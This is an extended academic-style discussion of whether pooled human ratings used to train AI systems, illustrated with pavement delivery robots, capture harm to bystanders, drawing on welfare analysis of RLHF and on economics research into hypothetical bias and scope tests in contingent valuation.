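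A panel judging delivery robots on the pavement would have to include people who walk there and never order from the robots. Contractors whom a company hires because they are available do not represent these pedestrians. Even a well-chosen panel does not measure anything by voting. It might decide that pedestrians must put up with robots passing close to them, and that decision could be legitimate even though the pedestrians still bear the whole loss.

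The choice of model affects whom the developer should recruit. Raters who are meant to have authority should mirror the population, so if one person in a hundred uses a wheelchair, a panel of a hundred should include about one wheelchair user. But if the developer wants evidence about harm, the raters must be able to recognise it. Coyne argues that often only people in the relevant situation can anticipate how a decision will harm them, drawing on standpoint epistemology, the view that what people can know depends partly on their social position. A developer who wants to know whether robots block wheelchairs would do better to recruit many more wheelchair users than their share of the population.

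A developer can use agreement between raters to check the ratings when the raters are all judging the same fact, but agreement is a good sign only if each rater is right more often than not. If fifteen raters judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority will be right about 79 percent of the time. If each is right only 40 percent of the time, say because the film makes the gap look wider than it was, the majority will be right about 21 percent of the time, and adding more raters will lower that figure further.

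Coyne recommends using different models for different questions. A company may reasonably have raters extend its taste when it chooses the robot's voice, but still need evidence from elsewhere about how close the robot can pass. Coyne also warns against presenting one model as another. If a company says its ratings are independent evidence of harm but removes raters who disagree with its staff, it appears to have handed over some responsibility for the result while keeping most of it.

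### The chain of conditions

For a set of ratings to measure what a system does to bystanders, four things have to be true:

- The rater sees what matters to the bystander.
- The rater understands how it affects that person.
- The rater reports this judgment sincerely.
- The pooling of the ratings keeps the size of the effect.

The first three conditions adapt Daniel Hausman's to someone judging on another person's behalf. The last is needed because a developer trains on thousands of ratings from many people rather than one careful judgment.

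A film may show the gap between robot and pedestrian without showing whether the pedestrian heard the robot coming. Even a rater who knows the exact gap may not know that it is trivial for one commuter and alarming for another who sees poorly. Sincerity helps only if the rater is answering the intended question. Coyne uses the term "fragmentation" for cases where instructions are so vague that some raters try to apply company policy, others an independent standard, and others their own authority. Even if all of them are sincere, the developer gets a mixture of answers to different questions. A choice between two films also records only which one the rater judged better, not by how much, so it can leave out the size of a loss even if every rater understood it.

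Later steps in the chain cannot repair an earlier failure. Averaging over many raters reduces random errors, but it doesn't supply a fact that none of them saw. The developer also can't tell from the ratings alone which condition failed, because a misinformed rater and a careless one can give the same rating.

### Who is entitled to the space

The size of a loss also depends on whether one measures it by willingness to pay or by willingness to accept. Suppose a pedestrian would pay at most $2 a month for robots to keep their distance but would want at least $9 a month to put up with close passes, and that faster delivery is worth $5 a month to a customer. The customer's gain is larger than the pedestrian's loss by the first measure but smaller by the second.

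Suppose a pedestrian would pay $2 for robots to pass farther away but, if entitled to that room, would want $9 to give it up, and suppose passing wide would cost the customer $5. If robots are entitled to pass close, they will, because the pedestrian's $2 would not cover the customer's loss. If the pedestrian is entitled to the room, the robots will pass wide, because the customer would offer at most $5. Neither side could gain from a further trade in either case, so an economist would call both outcomes efficient. These figures do not determine who should have had the right in the first place.

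Who has the right to the space has to be settled by law or by a moral argument. On a public pavement the pedestrian's claim seems stronger, since people walked there before the robots arrived. Willingness to accept would then be the right measure, as for the oil spills. A city could decide otherwise, for instance by marking a lane for robots, and a person who chose to walk in that lane might have to pay for more room.

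Sagoff would object to putting a price on some of these harms. He regards pollution as coercion rather than exchange, so deciding how much of it society should permit means deciding how far one person may use another's body or property without consent. He points out that pollution law in the United States grew out of rules against nuisance, not a comparison of costs and benefits. By this reasoning, a bruised ankle caused by a robot is a form of coercion rather than a trade on bad terms. The operator may owe compensation afterwards, but being willing to pay it would not make the injury permissible. The argument seems weaker when a robot only makes someone step aside, because people on a pavement constantly impose small inconveniences on each other without asking.

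A comparison between two films contains no price, but the question of entitlement still arises when someone asks whether the trained system has made a person better or worse off, because the answer depends on what the system is compared with.

### What pooled ratings do to each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, work out how a system trained on pooled ratings affects each person's welfare. They assume that people choose between two options according to the Bradley-Terry formula, with each person's utilities in place of the scores. They measure welfare relative to a system that tosses a coin between the options. For a single kind of decision, the welfare of person n is

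$$U_n = d_n \left(p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)$$

Here d_n is how much better close passing is for that person than wide passing (negative if it is worse), and p is the probability that the robot passes close. If the system faces many kinds of decision, the researchers average over them.

Their main result about RLHF applies when all the labels are pooled without regard to who gave them, as is usual. The trained system then gives everyone the same expected welfare as a lottery that draws one rater at random for each decision and has the robot do what that rater would choose. This is because training adjusts the scores until the system's choices match, on average, how often the raters chose each option. If 70 percent of the labels for a certain kind of encounter favour passing close, the system will tend to choose that 70 percent of the time. The lottery never draws anyone from a group missing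 from the pool.

### A worked example

Suppose a robot's route affects ten users and five bystanders. Compared with wide passing, close passing benefits each user by 1 unit, because the groceries arrive sooner, and harms each bystander by 4 units. The users gain 10 units in total and the bystanders lose 20, so close passing is worse overall by 10 units.

If all the raters share the users' view, each sees a difference of 1 in favour of close passing and picks it 73.1 percent of the time. The robot learns to do the same. Compared with a coin toss, total welfare is

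10 × 1 × (0.731 − 0.5) + 5 × (−4) × (0.731 − 0.5) = 2.31 − 4.62 = −2.31.

Now suppose the developer collects equal numbers of labels from all fifteen people. A bystander, for whom the difference is −4, picks close passing only 1.8 percent of the time. The pooled share is (10 × 0.731 + 5 × 0.018) / 15, or 49.3 percent. The robot is now slightly more likely to pass wide than close, and total welfare is +0.07, compared with +5 for a robot that always passed wide. The table gives each group's welfare, rounded.

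| How the robot decides | Share of close passes | Ten users | Five bystanders | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels from raters who share the users' view | 73.1% | +2.31 | −4.62 | −2.31 |
| Labels from all fifteen people | 49.3% | −0.07 | +0.13 | +0.07 |
| Always passes wide | 0% | −5.00 | +10.00 | +5.00 |

Adding the bystanders to the pool closes about a third of the gap between the worst result and the best. The rest remains because the bystanders already pick wide passing almost every time, so their choices can hardly show how much larger their loss is. If their loss doubled to 8 units each, they would pick close passing less than 0.1 percent of the time instead of 1.8 percent, and the robot's share of close passes would fall only from 49.3 to 48.7 percent.

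Omitting the bystanders and failing to measure how strongly they hold their preference are therefore separate faults, and correcting only one can make things worse. If the developer measured intensity perfectly but still asked only people who share the users' view, it would conclude that close passing is always better, and the total would fall from −2.31 to −5.

The outcome also depends on how decisively the robot acts on its scores. A developer might have it always take the option with the higher score. With labels from all fifteen people, wide passing scores slightly higher and the total rises to +5. But if an eleventh user joins the pool, close passing gets 50.8 percent of the labels, the robot always passes close, and the total is −4.5. Adding one person who gains 1 unit reverses the decision, and the bystanders lose 20 units as a result. In the data that Wojtowicz and colleagues examined,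 welfare varied more between people as choices became more decisive.

The people affected have a reason to exaggerate when asked for their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that when labels follow the Bradley-Terry formula, anyone in the pool can gain by choosing as if their preference were stronger than it is. If the ten users in the example picked close passing every time, the pooled share would rise from 49.3 to 67.3 percent and the total would fall to −1.73. The bystanders could do little to offset this, since they already pick wide passing 98.2 percent of the time. Remote raters have an advantage here, because they have no stake in how the pavement is used and so no reason to exaggerate.

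### Welfare floors

Wojtowicz and colleagues also show how a developer could maximise total welfare while guaranteeing that nobody falls below a chosen floor. The method gives extra weight only to people who would otherwise fall below that floor.

In the robot example, a floor of zero for everyone means that nobody may be worse off than with a coin toss. Users are worse off if the robot passes close less than half the time, and bystanders are worse off if it does so more than half the time. Only the coin toss satisfies both groups, so the total is zero. A looser floor might let each person lose up to half of the most they could gain. The robot could then pass close a quarter of the time, for a total of +2.5. This floor protects the users, because the highest total comes at their expense.

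A floor applies to a person's average, so it need not be so restrictive when there are many kinds of decision. Someone may lose from robots that pass close but gain from robots that keep off the pavement at rush hour. A person can also stay above the floor on average and still have a few very bad encounters.

The researchers tested the method on judgments by 2,387 people who had compared answers from language models. Ordinary RLHF left some of these people worse off than random choices would have, and so did a system that maximised total welfare. Floors removed the losses below the chosen level but reduced average welfare, mostly because they protected a small number of people whose preferences conflicted with the rest. All 2,387 were raters, and the researchers inferred each rater's welfare from that rater's own choices. To set a floor for a bystander, a developer would first have to find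 out what the bystander gains and loses.

The coin toss is a convenient baseline, but it is not neutral between users and bystanders, because it treats a robot that passes close half the time as normal. If pedestrians are entitled to room, the natural baseline is a robot that always passes wide, and a floor of zero then requires wide passing every time. If robots are entitled to pass close, the baseline is close passing, and the same floor requires close passing every time, because anything else would leave users worse off than the baseline. Changing the baseline adds the same amount to every total, so wide passing still has the highest total, but the change affects who counts as harmed and therefore whom the floor protects. One of the paper's other constraints lets the designer choose the reference point, for example the status quo. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices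 give power to whoever makes them, but they leave open who should make them.

### What the model assumes

The model treats each person's utility as linear, meaning that it is a weighted sum of listed features, which for the robot might be the gap, the speed and the delay. This is less restrictive than it sounds, because the designer can add a feature for anything that matters, such as a sharp increase in alarm when the gap falls below twenty centimetres. Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the assumption by adding squared terms in four sets of real choices. For choices about who should receive a kidney, this raised prediction accuracy from 87.8 to 89.1 percent. But a system that ignored the squared terms would have lost only about 1 percent of the achievable welfare for the kidney choices, and at most 4 percent in the other three sets.

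These tests changed the form of the features but could not reveal a missing one. If the robot's feature list omits whether the pedestrian heard the robot coming, the model treats a pass that startled the pedestrian the same as one the pedestrian expected. Any floor then holds only for the simplified description and may fail for the actual pedestrian.

The comparison with a lottery also requires raters to judge the same mix of situations that the system later meets. If they mostly see films of broad, empty pavements and the robot works on narrow, crowded ones, the system has to extrapolate, and its choices may not match what the raters would have picked.

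The most demanding assumption is that one person's units are comparable with another's. In the model, the size of a preference comes from how consistently a person chooses, so a bystander has a difference of −4 if they pick wide passing 98.2 percent of the time. But people may also be consistent because a question is easy, or inconsistent because they are tired. For example, a frightened person who answers carelessly would appear to have lost little.

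Even with perfect measurement, adding the units together requires a judgment about how much each person's units should count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that this judgment cannot come from utility theory alone. They accept that some comparisons are clear, such as one person's inconvenience from wearing a mask against another's severe illness. Many encounters with a robot involve less clear comparisons. In the example, close and wide passing have equal totals if a bystander's unit counts exactly half as much as a user's. If it counts less than half as much, close passing has the higher total, and the +5 for wide passing becomes a loss.

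Some of the results do not need this comparison. Whether a person is above a floor of zero depends only on their own preferences and the baseline, so doubling or halving their units makes no difference. A city that gave pedestrians the right to a wide pass could apply such a floor without deciding how many minutes of faster delivery would make up for frightening a pedestrian, but it would still have to know that pedestrians prefer the wide pass.

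## Experiments that compare stated with real choices

The calculations above take every choice at face value. But a person who answers a survey or clicks on a film gives up nothing, and might choose differently if something depended on the answer. Economists use the term "hypothetical bias" for the difference between what people say they would do and what they do when the choice is real. The 1993 panel believed that this bias made stated values too high, and economists have now run well over a hundred experiments to find out by how much.

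### The same question with and without payment

In a typical experiment, researchers randomly assign people to two groups and offer both the same good in the same words. One group has to pay and the other only imagines paying. Because the assignment is random, a large difference in the answers is probably due to the payment. Researchers usually divide the average stated value by the average real one, so a ratio of 1 means no bias and a ratio of 2 means that people stated twice what they paid.

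Comparing stated with real choices is easy with a pint of strawberries, which the researcher can hand over. Passive-use values are harder to test, because the researcher must be able to deliver something like a protected coast to the group that pays. Duffield and Patterson (1991), in *Field Testing Existence Values*, found a case where this was possible. Low flows in two small Montana streams threatened the spawning of two rare kinds of fish, and a new state law allowed the wildlife agency to lease water from willing sellers and leave it in the stream. The researchers and the Montana Nature Conservancy, a conservation charity, set up a real trust fund to pay for the leases.

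In November 1990, researchers began mailing surveys to almost 9,000 people with Montana fishing licences, about half of whom lived in the state. More than 5,000 received a charity's brochure and a letter requesting a donation, with boxes to tick for amounts from $10 to $250. About 2,400 others received the same brochure, but their letter said it was not a request for money and asked whether they would donate if someone contacted them in the next month, and how much. The table compares the two groups.

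| | Residents, real | Residents, stated | Non-residents, real | Non-residents, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters answered | 9% | 19% | 13% | 27% |
| Respondents who gave or said they would | 13% | 33% | 44% | 56% |
| Average per giver | $17.69 | $14.92 | $28.43 | $31.85 |
| Average per respondent | $2.24 | $4.64 | $12.60 | $17.36 |
| Average per delivered letter | $0.20 | $0.88 | $1.63 | $4.74 |

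People who said they would give named about the same amounts as real donors sent. The gap between stated and real giving came almost entirely from how many people said yes. For residents, the ratio of stated to real value is 0.8 per giver, 2.1 per respondent and 4.4 per letter. The per-letter ratio is right if people who threw the letter away didn't value the streams at all, and the per-respondent ratio is right if they were like those who replied. Nobody knows which assumption is closer to the truth.

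A third group received a letter from the University of Montana, without the brochure, about a fund that "could be established". In the first week, before any reminders went out, 21 percent of the residents who answered this letter said they would donate, compared with 34 percent of those who answered the charity's hypothetical letter. Neither letter involved real money, but the answers still depended on who was asking and what came in the envelope.

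Cash donations are also an imperfect standard. Duffield and Patterson acknowledge that someone who values the streams can leave the donating to others, so real gifts probably understate the streams' value. Poe and Vossler (2009), in *Consequentiality and contingent values*, add that hypothetical donors may promise too much to get a fund started. Some of the gap between stated and real donations may therefore come from asking for voluntary gifts. When Duffield, Neher and colleagues (2007), in *Field testing existence values for riparian ecosystems*, repeated the experiment and contacted people up to five times, stated donations averaged about double the real ones among both residents and non-residents.

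### How large the gap is

List and Gallet (2001) combined 29 studies of these experiments and found that people overstated their values by a factor of about 3 on average. *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation* (Murphy, Allen and colleagues, 2005) combined 28 studies with 83 results and reported a median ratio of stated to real values of only 1.35.

Much of this disagreement is between an average and a median. The average ratio in Murphy and colleagues' data was 2.60 because a few results were extreme, the largest being 25. If five hypothetical experiments gave ratios of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 12, the median would be 1.4 and the average 3.4. The median is the better measure of how far off a typical survey is, but a government that relies on many surveys also has to worry about the few that are far too high.

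The reviews also differ in which experiments they include. Murphy and colleagues left out studies of willingness to accept because there were too few. Two results from one study had ratios at least 17 times the average of the other willingness-to-accept results, and that study had obtained its real and stated values by different methods. Leaving these studies out was reasonable, but the review therefore covers only what people would pay and omits the compensation they would want, which is the relevant measure for a bystander with a right to the pavement.

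Larger reviews have since found figures in between. *Understanding hypothetical bias* (Penn and Hu, 2018) used 131 studies, and Hu's university described the overall gap as almost twofold (Crane, 2018, *In surveys, people say they'll pay twice what they're actually willing to*). Kanya et al. (2019) found an average ratio of 3.2 but a pooled ratio of 1.79, with large differences between studies. *Factors Explaining Hypothetical Bias* (Atozou, Tamini and colleagues, 2020) collected 462 results from 87 studies, with an average ratio of 2.11 and a median of 1.41. About a third of these results came from surveys that had tried to correct the bias. Without those results, the average was 2.52 and the median 1.58.

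A typical uncorrected survey therefore overstates real payments by roughly half, and a minority overstate them several times over. The size of the error varies from case to case, so dividing every survey total by a standard factor would not correct it. In the simplest model that Murphy and colleagues fitted, a stated value of about $7 was 1.8 times the real value, while one of about $27 was 2.6 times the real value. The reviews disagree about what else affects the error. According to the comparison by Atozou and colleagues, three reviews found less bias for private goods than for public ones, while another found more. *Task familiarity and contextual cues predict hypothetical bias in a meta-analysis* (2012) suggests that the bias depends partly on how well people know the task, which earlier reviews had not considered. Most people are unfamiliar with judging films of delivery robots.

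The bias can also go downwards. Most transport studies find that people value saving travel time less in surveys than their actual journeys imply, according to a definition quoted in *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments*, by Haghani, Bliemer and colleagues. An imagined delay takes up none of the respondent's time. A rater who watches a robot wait for ten seconds may likewise underrate how much waiting matters to the customer, or to a pedestrian who has to wait for the robot.

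Haghani and colleagues reviewed choice experiments, in which people choose between options that differ in several features. A rater's comparison is closer to this format than to a question about a single price, and they warn against applying evidence from one format to the other. They also sorted the real choices used for comparison by how realistic they were. Of the studies, 39 used experiments in which choices had at least some real consequences, and only seven observed people who did not know they were being watched. Most of this evidence on the gap between stated and real choices therefore compares one artificial setting with a somewhat less artificial one.

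### The reply from consequentiality

Defenders of contingent valuation dispute the relevance of all these figures. *Incentive and informational properties of preference questions* (Carson and Groves, 2007) applies standard economic theory to survey questions and separates consequential questions from inconsequential ones. A question is consequential if the respondent thinks the answer may influence what an agency does and cares about the result. If either condition is missing, every answer leaves the respondent equally well off, so the theory gives no reason to expect any particular answer, even a truthful one. On this view, an experiment with purely imaginary payments is weak evidence about a survey that a government has commissioned to help it make a decision.

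The argument needs only a little algebra. Suppose that a programme is worth v to a household, that it would cost the household c in tax, and that there is a chance q that this household's vote decides the matter. Voting yes instead of no then changes the household's expected position by

$$q\,(v - c)$$

This is positive whenever the programme is worth more than it costs, however small q is. The household should vote the same way whether its chance of deciding the matter is one in two or one in a million, and it has no reason to answer truthfully only if q is zero. The tax also has to be compulsory, and the vote must not affect what else the government offers. *A Meta-Analysis of SBC Contingent Valuation* (Whitehead, Haab and colleagues, 2025) describes a single yes or no question under these conditions as the dominant format in the field.

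Poe and Vossler collected the early tests. In four laboratory studies, participants were told how much cash they would receive and pay if a motion passed, so the experimenters knew the right vote for each person. Of 603 votes, 92 percent were right, and most mistakes occurred when little money was at stake.

Other experiments used a good that people wanted for themselves. Landry and List recruited visitors to a sports card show in Arizona and had them vote in groups on buying a souvenir ticket stub for everyone in the room. If a majority voted yes, everyone had to pay. In some groups a coin toss decided whether the result would count, and in others the vote was hypothetical. Carson and colleagues ran a similar experiment with other probabilities that the vote would count. The table gives the percentage who voted yes.

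| | Result certain to count | 80% chance | 50% chance | 20% chance | Imaginary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landry and List, $5 | 33 | – | 32 | – | 84 |
| Landry and List, $10 | 19 | – | 20 | – | 75 |
| Carson and colleagues, $10 | 46 | 41 | 48 | 44 | 60 |

Support hardly changed as the chance of a real result fell to one in five, then jumped when the chance was zero, which fits the theory well. But each figure comes from 46 to 96 people, so the experiments could easily have missed a difference of ten percentage points. The size of the jump also varied a lot between two very similar studies.

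Respondents to a real survey are not told how likely their answers are to affect the outcome. Vossler and Evans therefore asked students to vote on buying a recycling container for a classroom, and told one group only that more yes votes would make the purchase more likely. These students valued the container about as much as students whose vote was binding, while students in a hypothetical vote valued it roughly twice as highly.

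The most realistic test took place in North Scituate, a Rhode Island village that was considering a public water supply. In Johnston's survey, 48.4 percent of respondents said they would vote for it at $250 per household per quarter. The village later held a binding vote at that price, and 45.7 percent voted yes. The match is close, but the villagers were voting on their own tap water, which is far more familiar than a distant coast.

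The reply is therefore convincing only for respondents who believe that the survey matters and that they will have to pay. In a survey about a lake in Iowa, fewer than 7 percent of respondents thought that their answers would have no effect, and the values this group stated differed from everyone else's. But these beliefs were not randomly assigned, so people who distrusted the survey may have differed in other ways too.

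### Cheap talk and certainty questions

Researchers have also tried to remove the bias by changing the questionnaire. They can put a short script, known as cheap talk, before the question, telling respondents that people tend to overstate what they would pay and asking them to answer as if the money were real. They can also ask respondents afterwards how sure they are of their answer, and count an unsure yes as a no.

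Crane reports that in the experiments Penn and Hu reviewed, cheap talk reduced the gap between stated and real values by 41 percent. *Cheap talk efficacy under potential and actual Hypothetical Bias* (Penn and Hu, 2019), a later review of 67 studies, found that cheap talk lowered stated values by about 20 percent. The two figures are compatible. If people say they would pay $200 for something but would really pay only $100, a 20 percent reduction brings the stated value to $160, which closes 40 percent of the gap but leaves the stated value 60 percent too high.

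Results from individual studies are less consistent. In *Mitigating hypothetical bias in choice experiments*, Xhakollari, Asioli and Nayga examined twelve choice experiments that had tested cheap talk and published their scripts. Three found that it worked and four had mixed results. The scripts varied widely, and only about a tenth of the 172 they collected contained every part of the original version. A study that found cheap talk effective may therefore have used a script quite unlike the one a researcher plans to use.

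Certainty questions, which ask people how sure they are of their answers, do better than cheap talk. In Crane's account, they reduced the gap between stated and real choices by 99 percent on average, and stressing the importance of honest answers reduced it by 95 percent. Penn and Hu (2023), in *Adjusting and Calibrating Elicited Values Based on Follow-up Certainty Questions*, confirm that certainty questions outperform cheap talk, but also find that they can overcorrect. The result depends heavily on how sure people must be for the researcher to count their yes. In an invented example, 60 percent of people say yes, 45 percent are at least 7 out of 10 sure and 30 percent are at least 9 out of 10 sure. The researcher could report any of these figures, and only a comparison with real payments would show which one is right.

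A developer could easily ask raters how sure they are. This question screens out people who doubt what they would do themselves, but it has not been shown to screen out people who are wrong about somebody else. For example, a rater who is certain that thirty centimetres is plenty of room may be giving a firm opinion about something they have never experienced.

### Judgments about harm to others

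Raters are not asked to pay for anything, so experiments on moral choices are closer to their task. The best-known survey of moral choices for machines is the Moral Machine, a website that opened in 2016. Visitors saw a driverless car whose brakes had failed and chose which of two groups it should kill, such as its passengers or several people on a crossing. In *The Moral Machine experiment* (2018), Awad and colleagues analysed about 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories. The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old.

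Noothigattu and colleagues (2018) then built a system from the choices of about 1.3 million visitors. It predicted how each visitor would vote in a new dilemma and combined the predicted votes into a decision. This was an early attempt to train a machine on a crowd's judgments about harm to bystanders. Critics of the survey raised objections that also apply to ratings.

Visitors to the Moral Machine website were volunteers, many of them young men, and Awad and colleagues did not present them as representative. The site also forced them to choose which of two groups would die. When Bigman and Gray (2020) added the option of treating people equally, most people chose it, so the original format had made people appear to want distinctions that many of them rejected. Visitors were also told exactly who would die, while a real car has to act on rough probabilities and cannot detect a pedestrian's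 social status. Collecting 40 million answers made random error tiny but did not correct any of these problems. And since no visitor's choice put anyone in danger, the survey could not show what people would do when lives were at risk.

Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018) tested that last point in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*. They brought students at Ghent University one at a time into a room with two cages, one holding five mice and the other a single mouse, both connected to what looked like a shock machine. The experimenter explained that the five mice would receive a very painful but harmless shock in twenty seconds unless the student pressed a button to send the shock to the single mouse instead. No mouse was shocked, but the students did not know this in advance. Another group only read a description of the same situation and said what they would do.

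Of the 192 students who faced the mice, 84 percent pressed the button, while 66 percent of the 83 who only imagined the choice said they would. Students were about twice as likely to say they would leave the five mice to be shocked as to actually do so (34 against 16 percent). Given the group sizes, the true difference is probably between 7 and 29 percentage points. The students had also answered standard written dilemmas about sacrificing one person to save several, and those answers did not predict who would press the button. This finding is weaker evidence, because killing a person is different from shocking a mouse and a single button press is a crude measure of anyone's moral views.

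The students would not have felt the shock whichever way they chose. Choices still changed when only the consequences for others became real, which makes the experiment more relevant to raters than any study of payments. Students were more likely to act in the real version, a result that the research on money would not have led anyone to expect, because there people became less willing to pay when the payment was real. However, the students in the real version also stood beside live animals while a timer ran down, and the others read a text. Bostyn and colleagues therefore cannot separate the effect of believing that the shock was real from the effect of being in the room. Remote raters may believe that their choices have real effects, but they are never in the room with those affected.

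### Why a correction for money does not fit ratings

Zawojska (2019) separates two beliefs that the theory had often treated together. Policy consequentiality is the belief that the answer may affect what is done, and payment consequentiality is the belief that the respondent may have to pay for it. Respondents to a good contingent valuation survey hold both. A rater's answer may well change how thousands of robots behave, so raters who know what the ratings are for can hold the first belief, but they have no reason to hold the second because they pay nothing whatever they answer.

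In the formula q(v − c), v and c are the voter's own, so even a small q gives the voter a reason to be truthful. When a rater answers, v and c belong to other people, so q multiplies only the rater's concern for them. That concern competes with motives that do not shrink with q, such as finishing quickly or taking a stand.

In *Social Preferences or Sacred Values*, Chen and Schonger propose testing whether people care about a moral act itself by varying the chance that their decision has consequences. Someone who cares only about the outcome should make the same choice at any chance above zero, while someone who also cares about the act may switch. Suppose a rater gets 1 unit of satisfaction from supporting the principle that machines must always give way, but believes that giving way in this clip would cause harm that matters 10 units to them. If their vote is certain to decide the outcome,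 they will vote against the principle. If it has only a one in a hundred chance of doing so, the expected harm is 0.1 units and they will vote for the principle. Most raters are in the second situation because a reward model pools thousands of labels, and making the ratings count does not by itself change this.

Dividing reward scores by a correction factor would not repair such errors, because it would not change which clip ranks higher. If two clips are 2 points apart, halving every score lowers the predicted chance that raters prefer the higher-scoring clip from 88 to 73 percent, but that clip still ranks higher. By contrast, if a survey values a coast at $160 million and protecting it costs $100 million, halving the stated value reverses the decision. A correction factor estimated in dollars also has no meaning for reward scores, which have no unit and no zero.

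Bias in stated choices can change a ranking only if it differs between the two options. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects*, shows that the usual experiments do not measure this difference. One of his examples concerns how much a sustainability label adds to what people will pay for a food. Suppose people say they would pay $10 without the label and $14 with it, but really pay $5 and $9 (invented figures). The stated values are far too high, but the label adds $4 in both cases. If people really paid $10 and $11, the stated value of the unlabelled food would be right, but the stated effect of the label would be four times too large. Fitzgerald reanalysed three experiments and found that the bias in stated values and the bias in estimated effects can point in opposite directions.

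A rater who is equally overgenerous to every robot doesn't change the ranking. But a rater who feels neither the delay nor the fright may discount one more than the other, which can put the clips in the wrong order even if average ratings look accurate. The research on payments gives no estimate of that error, because its participants were choosing for themselves.

Developers can give raters a stake, for instance a bonus for agreeing with the majority or with the company's staff. The raters' choices then have real consequences for them, and they will probably take more care. But they will be trying to guess what the majority or the staff would choose, which helps the pedestrian only if those people already know how the pass affected the pedestrian.

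## Tests of consistency in scale, wording and repetition

Researchers cannot give every choice real consequences. When people value the damage from a past oil spill, or rate how badly a robot frightened someone else, nobody knows the correct answer, but researchers can still check whether the answers are consistent. Similarly, a bathroom scale that shows 20 kilograms for one suitcase and 20 kilograms for two is faulty, even if nobody knows what either suitcase weighs.

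Diamond and Hausman argued in 1994 that contingent valuation needs consistency tests to be credible. A scope test checks whether stated values rise with the amount of good or harm, and a poor response to the size of the damage was one of the five faults the 1993 panel listed. Other tests check whether answers stay the same when the question is reworded or repeated on a different day.

### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

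Economists hired by Exxon after the Alaska spill ran the best-known scope test. They had read that migrating waterfowl were dying in open ponds of waste oil in the south-western United States. In *Measuring Nonuse Damages Using Contingent Valuation*, Desvousges, Johnson and colleagues (1992) considered this a simpler and less emotional subject than the spill. Shoppers at two malls in Atlanta filled in a booklet about a proposed rule that would make owners cover the ponds with wire netting. After reading a reminder of their income and expenses, they stated the most their household would agree to pay each year, through higher prices, to prevent the deaths.

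The economists gave out three versions at random, which differed only in how many birds died.

| Birds dying each year | 2,000 | 20,000 | 200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the region's 8.5 million birds, as described | "much less than 1 percent" | "less than 1 percent" | "about 2 percent" |
| Average payment | $80 | $78 | $88 |
| Median payment | $25 | $25 | $25 |
| Respondents | 288 | 286 | 281 |

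The $8 difference in average payment between the smallest and largest number of birds could easily be due to chance. Given how widely the answers varied, the true difference probably lies between −$21 and +$37. Even at the top of that range, a hundred times as many birds would have raised the average payment by less than half. Desvousges later wrote that he had expected the survey to pass and was surprised by the result.

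The team also tested two programmes to limit the damage from oil spills. One covered only spills of less than 50,000 gallons, and the other also covered larger spills. According to Desvousges, this experiment produced similar results but received almost no attention.

### Embedding and moral satisfaction

In Kahneman's Ontario study, people likewise offered hardly more for all the lakes than for those in one region. Boyle, who worked on the bird study, describes Kahneman's early evidence for this insensitivity to scale as weak, and says his team set out to test the idea more rigorously.

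In 1992, Kahneman and Jack Knetsch reported an embedding effect in public services. They asked some people what they would pay for better disaster preparedness, and others what they would pay for just one part of it, better rescue equipment and personnel. Both groups offered about the same amount. People also offered less for the equipment if they had valued a larger package first.

Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people who name an amount are buying moral satisfaction, the warm glow that worried the panel. *Does Willingness to Pay Reflect the Purchase of Moral Satisfaction?* (Nickerson, 1995) re-examined this idea. If warm glow explains the bird study, the $80 measures that feeling and can't be scaled with the number of birds.

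Baron and Greene (1996), in *Determinants of insensitivity to quantity in valuation of public goods*, ran 11 experiments whose results generally did not fit the warm glow account. The results also did not fit the idea that people treat the question as a request for a contribution, or that they have a fixed budget for certain goods. Baron and Greene instead favour an explanation based on prominence, roughly the idea that people give most weight to whichever feature seems most important and neglect the others. If quantity is one of the neglected features, raters could also be insensitive to it, even though they don't pay or contribute anything.

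### Replies to the bird study

One defence of the respondents is that the booklet described the losses vaguely. Two thousand birds were about 0.02 percent of the region's waterfowl and 200,000 were about 2.4 percent, but readers saw only "much less than 1 percent" and "about 2 percent". Somebody who mainly wants the species to survive could reasonably offer similar amounts to prevent either loss, because neither threatens a population of 8.5 million. This defence is weaker for somebody who cares about each bird that drowns in oil.

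In early trials, Desvousges and colleagues also found that many people estimated what a programme would cost instead of what it was worth to them, so they added a sentence in bold type to discourage this. Anyone who still estimated the cost had good reason to give the same answer in all three versions, because the nets were the same however many birds died.

Each extra unit may also be worth less than the one before, as the panel accepted for the lakes. A scope test therefore can't require payment to rise a hundredfold when quantity does. But this makes the test hard to fail, since a defender can attribute almost any small rise in payment to the falling value of extra units.

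The study also asked an open question in a booklet, while the panel later recommended yes or no votes in long interviews. In *Contingent Valuation Surveys*, Carson argues that insensitivity to scope is unlikely to be typical of the method. Haab and colleagues concluded in 2013 that contingent valuation studies tend to pass scope tests. Boyle wrote more cautiously in 2010 that it remained difficult to establish whether values respond to scope.

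Boyle points out that these experiments are more demanding than shopping. A shopper sees a small and a large packet side by side, while each respondent in the bird study saw only one number. Boyle cites a study by Foster and Mourato in which people responded more to quantity when they could compare different amounts. A rater who sees two films together has the same advantage, and is likely to notice that a gap of ten centimetres is smaller than one of thirty. It is less clear whether a rater who sees only one film would score it according to the gap.

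### The adding-up test

Some economists want a stricter test, which allows for falling value. Suppose W(A) is the most a person would pay for good A, and W(B | A) is the most they would pay for good B once they have A and have paid for it. The most they would pay for both together should then be

$$W(A + B) = W(A) + W(B \mid A)$$

Someone who pays the most they are willing to pay for A ends up exactly as well off as before. The same is true if they then pay the most they are willing to pay for B. The two payments together are therefore the most they would pay for both.

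Suppose that protecting one stretch of coast is worth $40 to people, and that protecting a second is worth $25 once the first is safe (invented figures). They should then be willing to pay $65 for both. A survey that finds they would pay $45 for both passes the scope test, because $45 is more than $40, but fails the adding-up test by $20.

In practice, researchers usually ask a different group for each valuation, and tell the second group that the first stretch is already safe. The second group never paid the $40, so they have slightly more money than the formula assumes and might offer a little more. The effect should be tiny for most households, but it could be larger if people give from a small sum they set aside for good causes.

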